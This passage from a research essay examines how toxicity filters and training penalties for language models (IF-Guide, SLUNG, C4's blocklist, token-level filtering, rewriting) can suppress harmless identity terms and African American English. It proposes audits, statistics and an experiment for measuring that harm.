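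Their next test suggests otherwise. They estimated the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic prompts from nontoxic ones, then shifted the IF-Guide model's numbers towards the toxic side. The probability of toxicity rose to 1.0, meaning that every prompt led to at least one toxic continuation. A model that had never learned toxic language could not produce it, so IF-Guide seems to have trained the model to suppress such words. If it also suppresses some harmless words, the model may still interpret them correctly in a prompt.

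A small recognition test does not settle this. The team trained an ordinary and an IF-Guide version of Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions, then asked each to label 100 toxic and 100 nontoxic texts. The ordinary version correctly labelled 87.5% of the toxic texts and 27.0% of the nontoxic ones, and the IF-Guide version 76.7% and 34.0%. The team sees no sign of impairment. But both versions called most texts toxic, and their average accuracies of 57% and 55% are little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the ordinary version had little ability for IF-Guide to impair.

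### The texts missing from the fluency test

The perplexity and LAMBADA figures cover only text that Detoxify scored below 0.25. This filter is sensible because a detoxified model should predict toxic text badly, and that shouldn't count as a loss of fluency. But the filter also removes harmless text that Detoxify misjudges. The complaint about the stupid essay could not appear in the test, and nor could an affectionate AAE tweet with a swear word if Detoxify scored it like an insult. IF-Guide is most likely to reduce fluency on this kind of text, so the reported loss probably understates the loss on harmless text as a whole.

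IF-Guide used one classifier to label the references, score the output and choose the text for the fluency test. A harmless way of speaking that the classifier mislabels as abuse could therefore disappear from the model's output without worsening any of the scores.

The study did include a benchmark about demographic groups, BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia that researchers use to look for bias in what models write. Coalson and colleagues used it only to measure toxicity across all the groups combined. For Pythia-1B, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.186 to 0.054. A model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Muslims would do well on this measure.

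In one of the paper's sample outputs, a harmless sentence loses its meaning but can still pass as non-toxic. The prompt is "That is the Tagalog phrase for 'son of a". Untreated Llama-3.2-1B completed the idiom correctly and then generated abusive text, while the IF-Guide version continued with "blue face".

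## Removing documents compared with removing tokens

Many developers leave suspect text out of the training data instead of penalising it. A filter can discard a whole page because of one word, or remove only that word and keep the rest of the page.

### The C4 blocklist

Before Welbl and colleagues filtered the web collection C4 for their 2021 experiment, its creators had already removed every page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but these pages held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, while the pages that remained averaged about 430. Longer pages are more likely to contain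 at least one listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed, ahead of those that mentioned races or ethnicities. The team read a sample of 50 removed pages with the words "lesbian" and "gay", and classed 22% and 36% respectively as non-offensive or non-sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage. An error rate of 36% is high for a word as common as "gay", though the sample is small and most of it was apparently text the list is meant to catch.

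The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model assigned each page to its most likely variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

The 42% figure is uncertain because it depends on the statistical model that Deas and colleagues found unreliable on web text. If the pages misclassified as AAE contain more blocklisted words than everyday AAE does, the true loss of everyday AAE is below 42%.

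Deas and colleagues provide better evidence about the dialect itself. They ran a tool that detects 17 features of AAE grammar on C4 with and without the blocklist, and found that the blocklist made all the features rarer. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "she eight", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. The blocklist matches only words, so these sentences can only have been removed because of a listed word, often elsewhere on the page. For example, "She be telling people she eight" contains no listed word, but C4 would lose it if a listed swear word appeared further down the page.

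### Harm filters and mentions of people

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on five samples of web pages from 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They matched the names of people in the text to entries in Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their study broadly means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions, and two thirds were of Western men.

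The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The first five filters removed single sentences. The last two, which are meant to select for quality, removed whole documents that did not resemble a reference collection.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
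| Perspective (0.8 or more) | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, four of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men. They conclude that such filters do this consistently, but the figures for the fifth, Perspective, hardly differ between groups. People's origin had no consistent effect. C4's blocklist removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, and HateBase removed more.

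Part of the gender gap probably comes from the filters working as intended, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The researchers did not check which of the removed sentences were harmless, so the gap does not show that the filters removed harmless text. They also counted only people with a Wikidata entry, so they would not have counted the removal of a sentence like "I am a gay man".

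The choice of filter strongly affected which text was removed. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The document filters discarded the most text and were ineffective against toxicity. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such a test on a commercial model's data. The same study surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers no longer release their filters. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* notes that some developers report filtering for safety, but that none describe their methods or how much data they remove.

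### Removing medicine and keeping biology

The best evidence that narrower filtering spares harmless text comes from an experiment on medical knowledge rather than toxicity. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know little medicine but still know biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because small models are too weak to show such knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

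The researchers labelled tokens using a tool that breaks down a language model's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if at least two medical features were strongly active on it, then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity. They trained a small classifier on these labels that reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. A second classifier, built on the same network, judged whole documents.

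They tested two kinds of token filter. One masked the loss on medical tokens, as in SLUNG. The other also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model could not read it as context.

For the main comparison, the researchers varied the token and document filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. At equal loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering consistently had lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering, so token filtering did less unintended harm for the same effect.

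The labels suggest why. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the documents would needlessly discard the other half. It would also leave many medical tokens in the remaining data, because 77% of all documents contained at least one.

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. The largest model with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

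Rathi and Radford did not test toxicity, identity terms or dialect, and there is reason to doubt that their result would fully carry over. Much medical vocabulary, such as "catheter", rarely appears in other text, but abusive and harmless sentences share most of their words, including "gay". The researchers make a similar point in explaining why their models could still learn to refuse medical questions. To refuse them, a model without medical training only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, whereas a model trained without toxic text has still seen the same words in harmless contexts.

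Their training data would also have been poorly suited to testing for harm to AAE, because it contained almost none. Deas and colleagues count only about 16,000 documents that are likely to be AAE among the 1.8 billion in FineWeb-Edu, or 0.0009%.

The biology score may also overstate how well the token filter works. Rathi and Radford used their labelling method to remove unrelated tokens from the test texts. If the method mistook some biology words for medicine and removed them, the test left out the harmless words most likely to be wrongly filtered. IF-Guide's fluency test had a similar weakness.

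### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford also tested how much a token filter depends on good labels by randomly flipping a share of their classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in the training signal and some harmless ones dropped out. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective at removing medical ability. Beyond a certain point, further errors made little difference.

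A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier. It catches nearly all the medical text along with much of the harmless text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. The researchers found that as models grew, stricter filters moved them closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere, but also made predictions worse on all text.

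This remedy only works if enough harmless text of each kind remains. Random errors ensure that it does because they affect every word at about the same rate, whereas a toxicity classifier's errors are concentrated on particular words. If a word has 250 harmless uses, flipping 10% of labels at random removes about 25 of them. A classifier that treats the word itself as toxic could remove all 250 and still be over 99% accurate on the text as a whole. A stricter threshold would then worsen the problem for that word, and a larger model would have no harmless uses of it to learn from.

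Another of their results is more encouraging for detoxification, where most labels apply to whole comments. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. Unlike document classifiers, they could also improve on labels from a weaker classifier.

But comment labels may work less well for identity terms. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, about 58% of those containing the word "gay" were toxic. If every token is given its comment's label, "gay" will be labelled toxic most of the time. A classifier that uses the surrounding words could still learn to separate insults from other uses, but nobody has shown that it would.

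### Two ways to lose a harmless word

A filter can remove a harmless word because the word is near flagged text or because the filter flags the word itself. Narrower filtering reduces the first kind of loss but not the second, which it can make worse.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pages with 500 tokens each, an identity term has 250 harmless uses. A document filter removes the 40 most abusive pages, which happen to contain ten of those uses. The term therefore loses 4% of its harmless uses, the same as the share of pages removed.

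A token filter flags 2,000 tokens, a tenth as many as the document filter discards. But its classifier associates the term with abuse, and 100 of the flagged tokens are harmless uses of it. The filter therefore removes 40% of the term's harmless uses but only 0.4% of the collection's tokens.

The same bias can do less damage in a document filter than in a classifier that scores each token separately, because one word has little effect on the score of a 500-token page.

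Now suppose that people often use the term when they reply to abuse or describe it, so that 60 of the 250 harmless uses are on pages the document filter removes. Suppose also that the token classifier uses context well and flags only 10 of them.

| | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens discarded in either case | 20,000 (4%) | 2,000 (0.4%) |
| Harmless uses lost, biased token classifier | 10 (4%) | 100 (40%) |
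| Harmless uses lost, better classifier and more shared pages | 60 (24%) | 10 (4%) |

The token filter keeps more harmless uses than removing whole pages does if it flags a smaller share of them than the removed pages contain. The total amount of text discarded doesn't affect this comparison.

Every flagged use counts as lost in these figures. With a masked loss, the model can still use the word as context, so the damage to its understanding may be smaller than 40% suggests.

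A token filter cannot remove more harmless text than a document filter if both use the same list of flagged tokens and the document filter removes any page with at least one of them, as C4's blocklist did. Every harmless use that the token filter removes is on a page that the document filter removes entirely. Applied to single tokens, C4's blocklist would have kept every sentence like "She be telling people she eight", since "be" is not on it. Both filters would have removed reclaimed slurs on the list.

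Many fine-grained methods still penalise harmless words because of toxic words nearby. In "Shut up, you stupid gay man", for example, both SLUNG and IF-Guide could penalise "gay" because it follows "stupid".

None of the studies above measured both kinds of loss for the same term. C4 shows that the first kind can be large, and the audits of moderation services show that classifiers often make the second kind of error, at least on some texts. Which loss is larger will depend on the term, the classifier and the collection.

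### Rewriting toxic text

A developer can also keep the page and reword the toxic part. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, rewrite posts from a collection of hate speech. They used a smaller model, trained on the original posts, to identify toxic wording. At each step, the software lowered the scores of tokens to which the smaller model gave a much higher probability than Qwen did. It produced 18 versions of each post and chose the one with the best score, which gave equal weight to low toxicity, as measured by Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original.

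If toxicity and similarity have equal weight, a rewrite scores higher without a group's name whenever removing the name lowers the toxicity score more than the similarity score. For example, if removing "gay" lowers Detoxify's score by 0.20 and the similarity score by 0.05 (invented numbers), the version without "gay" scores higher.

In the published examples of such rewrites, "Noisy black chicks" became "noisy chicks", and a threat to stab a Muslim family became "Every time I see your family, I just want to intervene harshly." The second rewrite removes the family's religion but keeps a hint of violence. Another replaces an antisemitic slur with "the Jews" but keeps the claim that they had taken control, which teaches a model to connect an ordinary group name with a conspiracy theory.

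Shao and colleagues then trained several models on 640 of the rewritten posts. For GPT-2 XL, the probability of toxicity on prompts about groups, as measured by Detoxify, fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The perplexity of its output rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the output became much more repetitive. The method is meant for cleaning pretraining data, but here they used the rewritten posts only to train finished models a little further. They also did not compare rewriting the posts with deleting them.

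Shao and colleagues listed the 50 most characteristic words of the original posts and called them toxic. The list includes "black", "gay" and "jews", as well as "love", "good" and "kids". In GPT-2 XL's output, these words fell from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens on prompts about the kinds of hate covered in training. Shao and colleagues treat this as a reduction in toxic vocabulary, but a model that stopped mentioning gay people would also score better on this measure. The team did not test how the models handled harmless text about groups.

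They also give examples of words that disappeared completely from the rewritten posts. Many are slurs, insults or misspellings, but the examples also include "waterfall", "pillow" and "informative". This is weak evidence of suppression, because a word that occurs only once or twice can easily vanish in any paraphrase. A more useful measure would be how often "gay" or "black" survived in posts where the word itself was not an insult.

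Two of the lost words, "belike" and "mane", could be dialect or slang for "be like" and "man", though the list gives no context. Shao and colleagues expect the process to remove "non-standard spellings" and acknowledge that it can weaken tone, style and sarcasm. If a filter sent harmless AAE to such a rewriting model, the model might well turn it into standard English.

For dialect, rewriting could do more harm than masking. Suppose that "be" follows "She" in 40 of 100 places in a set of AAE posts, and that a biased classifier flags 30 of the 40. If the developer masks those 30, an ideal model learns from the other 70 places and gives "be" a probability of 10/70, or 14%. If the developer rewrites them as "She is", the model learns from all 100 and gives "be" a probability of 10%. Rewriting also removes "She be" from the context, so the model has fewer chances to learn what it means.

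## How to test for suppression of groups and dialects

The experiments on SLUNG, IF-Guide and sentence rewards reported averages, so a developer who adopts one of these methods does not know how it treats AAE or text about gay people. Existing technology is enough to find out. The easiest check is to look, before training, at which harmless words the penalty covers. The developer also has to test the trained model, because it may keep using a penalised word or stop using one that was not penalised.

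### Which harmless tokens the penalty covers

The developer needs a sample of the actual training text, drawn without regard to its toxicity labels, such as posts containing "gay" or posts in AAE. Members of the group judge which posts are harmless. The audit then measures, for each group,

$$\text{share penalised} = \frac{\text{penalised tokens in the group's harmless text}}{\text{all tokens in the group's harmless text}}$$

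and compares it with the same share for other harmless text. An overall share can hide a lot. If a penalty covers 1% of the tokens in harmless posts about gay men, it may still cover the word "gay" in 15% of its harmless uses. The identity term therefore needs its own count. For AAE, the developer should count separately the words where the dialect differs from standard English, such as "be" in "She be telling people she eight."

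Counting flagged tokens is enough for a masked loss, which treats them all alike. Active penalties, such as SLUNG's unlikelihood loss and IF-Guide's reversed loss, push some tokens down harder than others, so the developer should add up the strength of the push on each flagged token instead.

The labels must not come from the classifier under test. Dorn and colleagues offer a good model, with separate labels for in-group authors and outsiders and an "uncertain" option. They also note that nobody has settled how many members of a group must call a use harmful before it counts as harmful. Because members of a community can disagree widely, the audit should apply more than one rule. For example, it could first count a post as harmless if most annotators say so, and then only if all of them do. If the penalty covers much more of the group's text under both rules, disagreement is an unlikely explanation.

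### How a classifier misjudges a group

Most penalties start from a classifier's scores. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduces metrics that distinguish several ways those scores can go wrong. Three of them use AUC, the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, and differ in where the two texts come from. "Background" means text that does not mention the group.

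| Metric | Toxic text from | Harmless text from | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless text about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Group | Harmless text about the group outscores toxic text elsewhere, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Group | Background | Toxic text about the group scores below harmless text elsewhere, so missed toxicity is likely |

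Suppose that two harmless texts about gay men score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic ones score 0.7 and 0.9. In the background data, two harmless texts score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.5 and 0.8. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, but BPSN AUC is only 0.75, because the harmless text about gay men at 0.6 outscores the toxic background text at 0.5. Subgroup AUC misses this error because it only compares texts about gay men with each other.

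If the 0.6 were 0.4, all three metrics would equal 1, although harmless text about gay men would still score higher than other harmless text. Borkan and colleagues added the Average Equality Gap to detect such shifts. For harmless text, it is one half minus the probability that a random background text outscores a random text about the group. A value of 0 means no shift. In this example the value is 0.5, which means that every text about the group scores higher. Small shifts matter when a penalty uses the score itself, as the rewards based on Perspective do, because a harmless text at 0.4 is then penalised more than one at 0.1.

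None of these metrics uses a threshold, which makes them convenient for comparing classifiers. But penalties often do, so the metrics cannot replace the count of penalised tokens. For example, SLUNG's thresholds of 0.0001 and 0.99 apply to the same scores but could cover very different shares of AAE. The metrics also depend on correct labels, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators misread AAE as toxic and the classifier learns to do the same, its BPSN AUC for AAE will look good.

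### Sentences written to expose particular mistakes

Functional tests check for specific errors using short sentences whose correct label is clear. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people who worked for organisations concerned with online hate, then wrote 3,728 such sentences for 29 tests. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

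The table shows the percentage of test cases that two commercial services classified correctly in December 2020 and January 2021. For Perspective, the researchers used its "identity attack" score.

| Type of case | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about a group | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statements about a group | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Objections that quote hate | 15.6 | 79.8 |
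| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| All hateful cases | 89.5 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless cases because it flagged so little, but it missed 91% of the hateful ones. An audit of false positives therefore has to include toxic text too.

HateCheck's contrasting cases could also be used to test token penalties. A developer could run the labelling method on the 1,165 harmless cases and count how often it marks the group's name. A narrow penalty might cover "hate" in "I hate immigrants" but should cover nothing in "I love immigrants". Neither SLUNG nor IF-Guide includes such a test.

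Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Their test cases have no surrounding conversation, and Hartmann and colleagues note that they do not cover dialects. The follow-up *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Developers who want to test AAE grammar need to add their own sentence pairs, such as "She be telling people she eight" and "She is always telling people she is eight."

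### The difference between loss gaps

Once the model is trained, the developer can test whether the penalty made it worse at predicting the group's text. The loss gap alone is not enough, because a penalty may raise the loss on all text. The useful figure is the loss gap for the group's harmless text, $G$, minus the loss gap for matched comparison text, $M$:

$$D = \big[L_{\text{detox}}(G)-L_{\text{base}}(G)\big]-\big[L_{\text{detox}}(M)-L_{\text{base}}(M)\big]$$

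Here $L_{\text{detox}}$ is the detoxified model's loss and $L_{\text{base}}$ the untreated model's. Each bracket is the logarithm of the factor by which perplexity rose. With the factors that Xu and colleagues found for PPLM, 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms and 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets, this gives

$$D = \ln 4.3 - \ln 2.1 = \ln\frac{4.3}{2.1} \approx 0.72 \text{ per token}.$$

PPLM made the average token in the identity tweets about half as likely as it would have been if PPLM had affected those tweets only as much as the WAE ones, since $e^{0.72}$ is about 2. For AAE, the figure corresponding to 0.72 is only about 0.03 for PPLM and 0.1 for GeDi and for further training.

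The figure of 0.72 is only a rough estimate because the identity tweets were not in matched pairs. Good matched pairs differ only in the identity term, as in "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man", or state the same message in both dialects.

The developer should also record the loss on the identity term and, for AAE, on the words that differ between the two versions, because averaging the loss over a whole text can hide damage to one word.

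The developer should report the loss per text as well as per token, since "Imma" and "I'm going to" may have different numbers of tokens. A small $D$ does not rule out suppression, because an output filter can remove nearly all mentions of a group while hardly changing the loss.

### How many texts are enough

A measured difference may be due to the choice of texts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty. The developer computes $D$ for each matched pair, then divides the standard deviation of these values by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average $D$.

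Suppose 400 pairs of tweets give an average $D$ of 0.10 for AAE, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error is $0.80/\sqrt{400} = 0.04$, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18. The penalty probably harmed AAE more, but the extra harm could be anywhere from very small to nearly twice the estimate.

The developer can also plan the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $s$, the test needs about

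$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. In this example, that is about 500 pairs for a difference of 0.10 and 2,000 for a difference of 0.05.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but tweets by the same author are not, nor are HateCheck cases made from the same template. When Miller accounted for such clusters in a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the standard error in the AAE example also tripled, the interval would run from -0.14 to 0.34, and the developer could not tell which dialect was harmed more. *evalci* (2026) provides software for these calculations.

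A confidence interval based on texts does not account for random variation in training, since two runs of the same recipe produce different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same model to measure how much they differ when there is no real effect. The equivalent for a toxicity penalty is to train two models without the penalty, using different random seeds, and calculate $D$ between them. If $D$ is often as large as 0.05 between such pairs, a value of 0.05 for the penalised model is weak evidence that the penalty had an effect.

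The same paper uses equivalence tests, which guard against another common mistake, concluding that a penalty is harmless after testing too few texts to detect harm. In an equivalence test, the developer decides beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, say 0.05, and claims that the penalty is safe for AAE only if the whole interval lies between -0.05 and 0.05.

### Finding text in the dialect

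The results are only as reliable as the test text. Researchers get AAE from three kinds of sources, each with a different fault: existing tweets and interviews, people paid to rewrite standard English, and software that changes the grammar.

The largest recent collection of paired tweets is REAL-AAE, from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. It has 17,479 natural AAE tweets, each with a standard English version written by Google's Gemini. Three AAE speakers, none from the South, checked 2,000 of the pairs and agreed with each other on whether the meaning matched in 91.3% of cases. The collection is limited to tweets, and people write differently on social media than elsewhere. Consent is also a problem, because the project that collected the tweets inferred the writers' race from location and network data instead of asking them.

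Interviews come closer to everyday speech. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from the public Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). They used only interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, because people may shift towards standard English with strangers. Only 14 of the 500 turns they annotated contained habitual "be", so test sentences full of dialect features would misrepresent ordinary AAE. The interviews have no standard English versions, so an auditor would have to commission some to calculate $D$.

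For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. The speakers checked each other's rewrites for naturalness, and other people checked that the meaning was unchanged. The resulting benchmark, ReDial, avoids the consent problem with tweets, and its questions have known answers. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% in standard English to 71.6% in AAE when it answered directly. But because the problems began as standard English test questions, the benchmark does not show what AAE speakers would choose to ask or how they would phrase it unprompted.

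The easiest way to get dialect text for testing is to rewrite standard English with rules. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents software that can add 189 grammatical features to standard English, covering 50 dialects. It applies each feature 100%, 60% or 30% of the time, depending on how common linguists consider it in the dialect. Dialect speakers checked 92 of the rules, and each was more than 81% accurate. However, only one of the 72 speakers represented urban African American English. The rules also leave out vocabulary and may not match how people spell their own dialect.

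Studies disagree about whether rule-made text exaggerates the problem. Ziems and colleagues found that it did slightly for Indian English. Their model scored 77.2 on standard English questions, 70.8 on the rule-made version and 72.3 on a version that speakers had corrected. Lin and colleagues found the opposite for AAE: adding features by rule lowered scores less than human rewriting did. The second result is more relevant here because it concerns AAE and because the human writers could change the originals however they chose. In the Indian English test, speakers only corrected or removed faulty changes, so their version could add little that the rules had missed.

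Rule-made text is still useful for isolating grammar. A developer can change only "is" to habitual "be" and check whether the penalty changes. To estimate how much the penalty harms AAE speakers, the developer needs text that AAE speakers wrote or spoke. Nobody appears to have tested the same model on REAL-AAE, ReDial or the CORAAL excerpts before and after applying a toxicity penalty.

Whatever the source, the people who supply or judge the text should know how developers will use it. Ziems and colleagues obtained their annotators' consent and require users of the software to agree not to use it for mockery or impersonation.

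### What the model writes and how it answers

To test whether a detoxified model avoids mentioning a group, the developer can ask the untreated and detoxified models to summarise the same harmless stories, some about a gay couple and some about a retired couple. If the detoxified model drops "gay" much more often than the untreated model does, but not "retired", the penalty has probably suppressed the word "gay".

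For dialect, the interview test of De Timmerman and colleagues is a good starting point. They gave each model five turns of conversation and a one-line summary of what the next turn should convey, which fixed the content and made the form easier to compare. They generated 50 continuations per excerpt and used an older classifier to count AAE features. One of the language models detected these features better in their tests, with an F1 of 0.91 against the classifier's 0.73, but they preferred a tool independent of the models they were testing.

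AAE speakers also need to judge the output, because Dunlap and McCoy found that models asked to write in AAE reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three AAE speakers compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged how well each continuation matched the dialect, how natural it was, and whether it was exaggerated. The researchers were testing a way to reduce dialect bias, but the same comparison would work for a toxicity penalty.

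To test understanding, the developer can give the model the same task in African American English (AAE) and standard English and grade the answers, as ReDial does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* asked models whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, it counted only tweets whose label stayed the same after Gemini translated them into standard English and back. The six models still gave different labels to the AAE and standard English versions of 13% to 48% of these tweets. To measure how much a penalty adds to these gaps, the developer would have to test the model before and after applying it.

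Identity terms need a similar test, using ordinary requests. "I am a gay man looking for a dentist" should get as useful an answer as "I am a tall man looking for a dentist". Graders should count evasions and changes of subject as well as refusals.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the developer should sample more than one per prompt, but adding new prompts helps more than sampling more answers. In an example by Miller, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, and even unlimited answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds.

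### Mistakes that hide the harm

Choosing the harmless test text with the classifier that guided the training is the easiest way to miss collateral suppression. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 25 of 100 harmless AAE posts, and the penalty raises the loss by 1.0 on those posts and by 0.04 on the rest. The true average increase is 0.28. If the same classifier selects the test posts, it excludes the 25 it flagged, and the measured increase is 0.04. IF-Guide's fluency test had this flaw. Using a different automatic classifier only partly solves the problem, because it may have learned similar mistakes from similar comments.

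Average perplexity on general text cannot replace results by group. Welbl and colleagues report that AAE makes up 0.07% of C4's documents. If a penalty raised the loss by 1.0 on each of those documents and left the rest unchanged, the average loss would rise by only 0.0007.

Toxicity scores can also reward a model for avoiding any mention of a group. Suppose that 40 of a model's 1,000 outputs mention gay people, 10 of them abusively. After detoxification, only four do, one of them abusively. The number of abusive outputs has fallen by 90%, but a quarter of the mentions are still abusive, and 27 of the 30 harmless mentions have disappeared. A safety report should therefore give the number of harmless mentions alongside the number of abusive ones.

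### The missing experiment

No published experiment has compared how penalties on documents, sentences and tokens affect groups and dialects. Results from separate studies cannot replace such a comparison, because the studies used different models, data and classifiers.

A fair comparison would start every model from the same checkpoint and use the same training text. The labels for documents, sentences and tokens should all come from classifiers trained on the same comments. At each of the three levels, the researchers would try both a masked loss and an unlikelihood loss, at four strengths each. For the masked loss, a stronger setting covers more text, while for the unlikelihood loss it could also give the penalty more weight. That makes 24 penalised models. (Masking a whole document is practically the same as deleting it.)

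Each penalised model needs a control that penalises the same number of tokens chosen at random, in stretches of the same length. If the random penalty hurts AAE as much as the real one, the classifier's bias is not the main cause.

Including one untreated model, the design has 49 models, or 147 if the researchers train each three times. At the scale of SLUNG's experiments, with one billion parameters and about 4 billion tokens per model, training all 147 would take about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, or 2,500 hours on one graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. A university group could probably manage this. Starting from a late checkpoint may understate the harm, so the researchers should repeat the most important comparisons with models trained from scratch.

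Researchers have to compare the methods at equal toxicity, because a weak penalty will suppress identity terms and dialects less than a strong one. People should rate the toxicity, since an automatic score would favour the method that best fits the classifier's mistakes. If about 5% of outputs are toxic, rating 1,900 of them gives a standard error of half a percentage point. A classifier could first narrow down which penalty strengths to rate. Raters should include AAE speakers, and the researchers should check that toxicity also matches on AAE prompts. If masking cannot reduce toxicity as far as unlikelihood can, they should compare the two at the lowest level that both reach.

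The main outcomes would be $D$ for whole texts, $D$ for individual identity terms and dialect forms, the rate of harmless mentions, and the quality of answers. If all of them improve as the penalty narrows, narrower penalties reduce the harm. If $D$ falls for whole texts but rises for the word "gay", narrower penalties concentrate the harm on that word. If results improve for text about gay people but worsen for AAE, they shift the harm from one group to another.

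To test whether the labels cause the suppression, the researchers would ask group members to correct the labels on text about their group or in their dialect, then train another set of models with nothing else changed. If $D$ shrinks, the original labels caused at least part of the suppression, which the two 2021 studies could only infer.

### What outsiders can test

People can test a model's behaviour without access to its weights or training data, as Hartmann and colleagues did with moderation services. Small audits of this kind are cheap. At the prices and limits that Hartmann and colleagues list, running all of HateCheck through Google's service would have cost about $1.90 and taken about six minutes.

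Researchers outside the company can run similar tests on chatbots and other commercial language models. De Timmerman and colleagues collected 15,000 continuations from commercial models, and Lin and colleagues tested ReDial on several. Outsiders can also swap identity terms in ordinary requests, count what the model leaves out of summaries, and ask members of the group being tested to compare the answers. They can calculate loss only if the company reveals the model's probabilities for the tokens in a given text.

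Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a toxicity penalty caused a problem. A company rarely offers an otherwise identical model without the penalty, and a refusal may come from a separate filter. Comparing successive versions of a product doesn't solve this, since companies change many things at once. Open models help only if the developer publishes versions from before and after detoxification.

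Outside testers should save the full outputs, with the date and model version, not just the toxicity scores, because after Perspective closes they will need to rescore the old outputs with the same replacement tool they use for new ones.

Developers could make outside audits much more informative without releasing their training data. For each common identity term and each dialect form on a list, they could publish how often it occurs in the training text, how often the penalty covers it, and how many uses in a random sample of those covered were judged harmless by members of the group.
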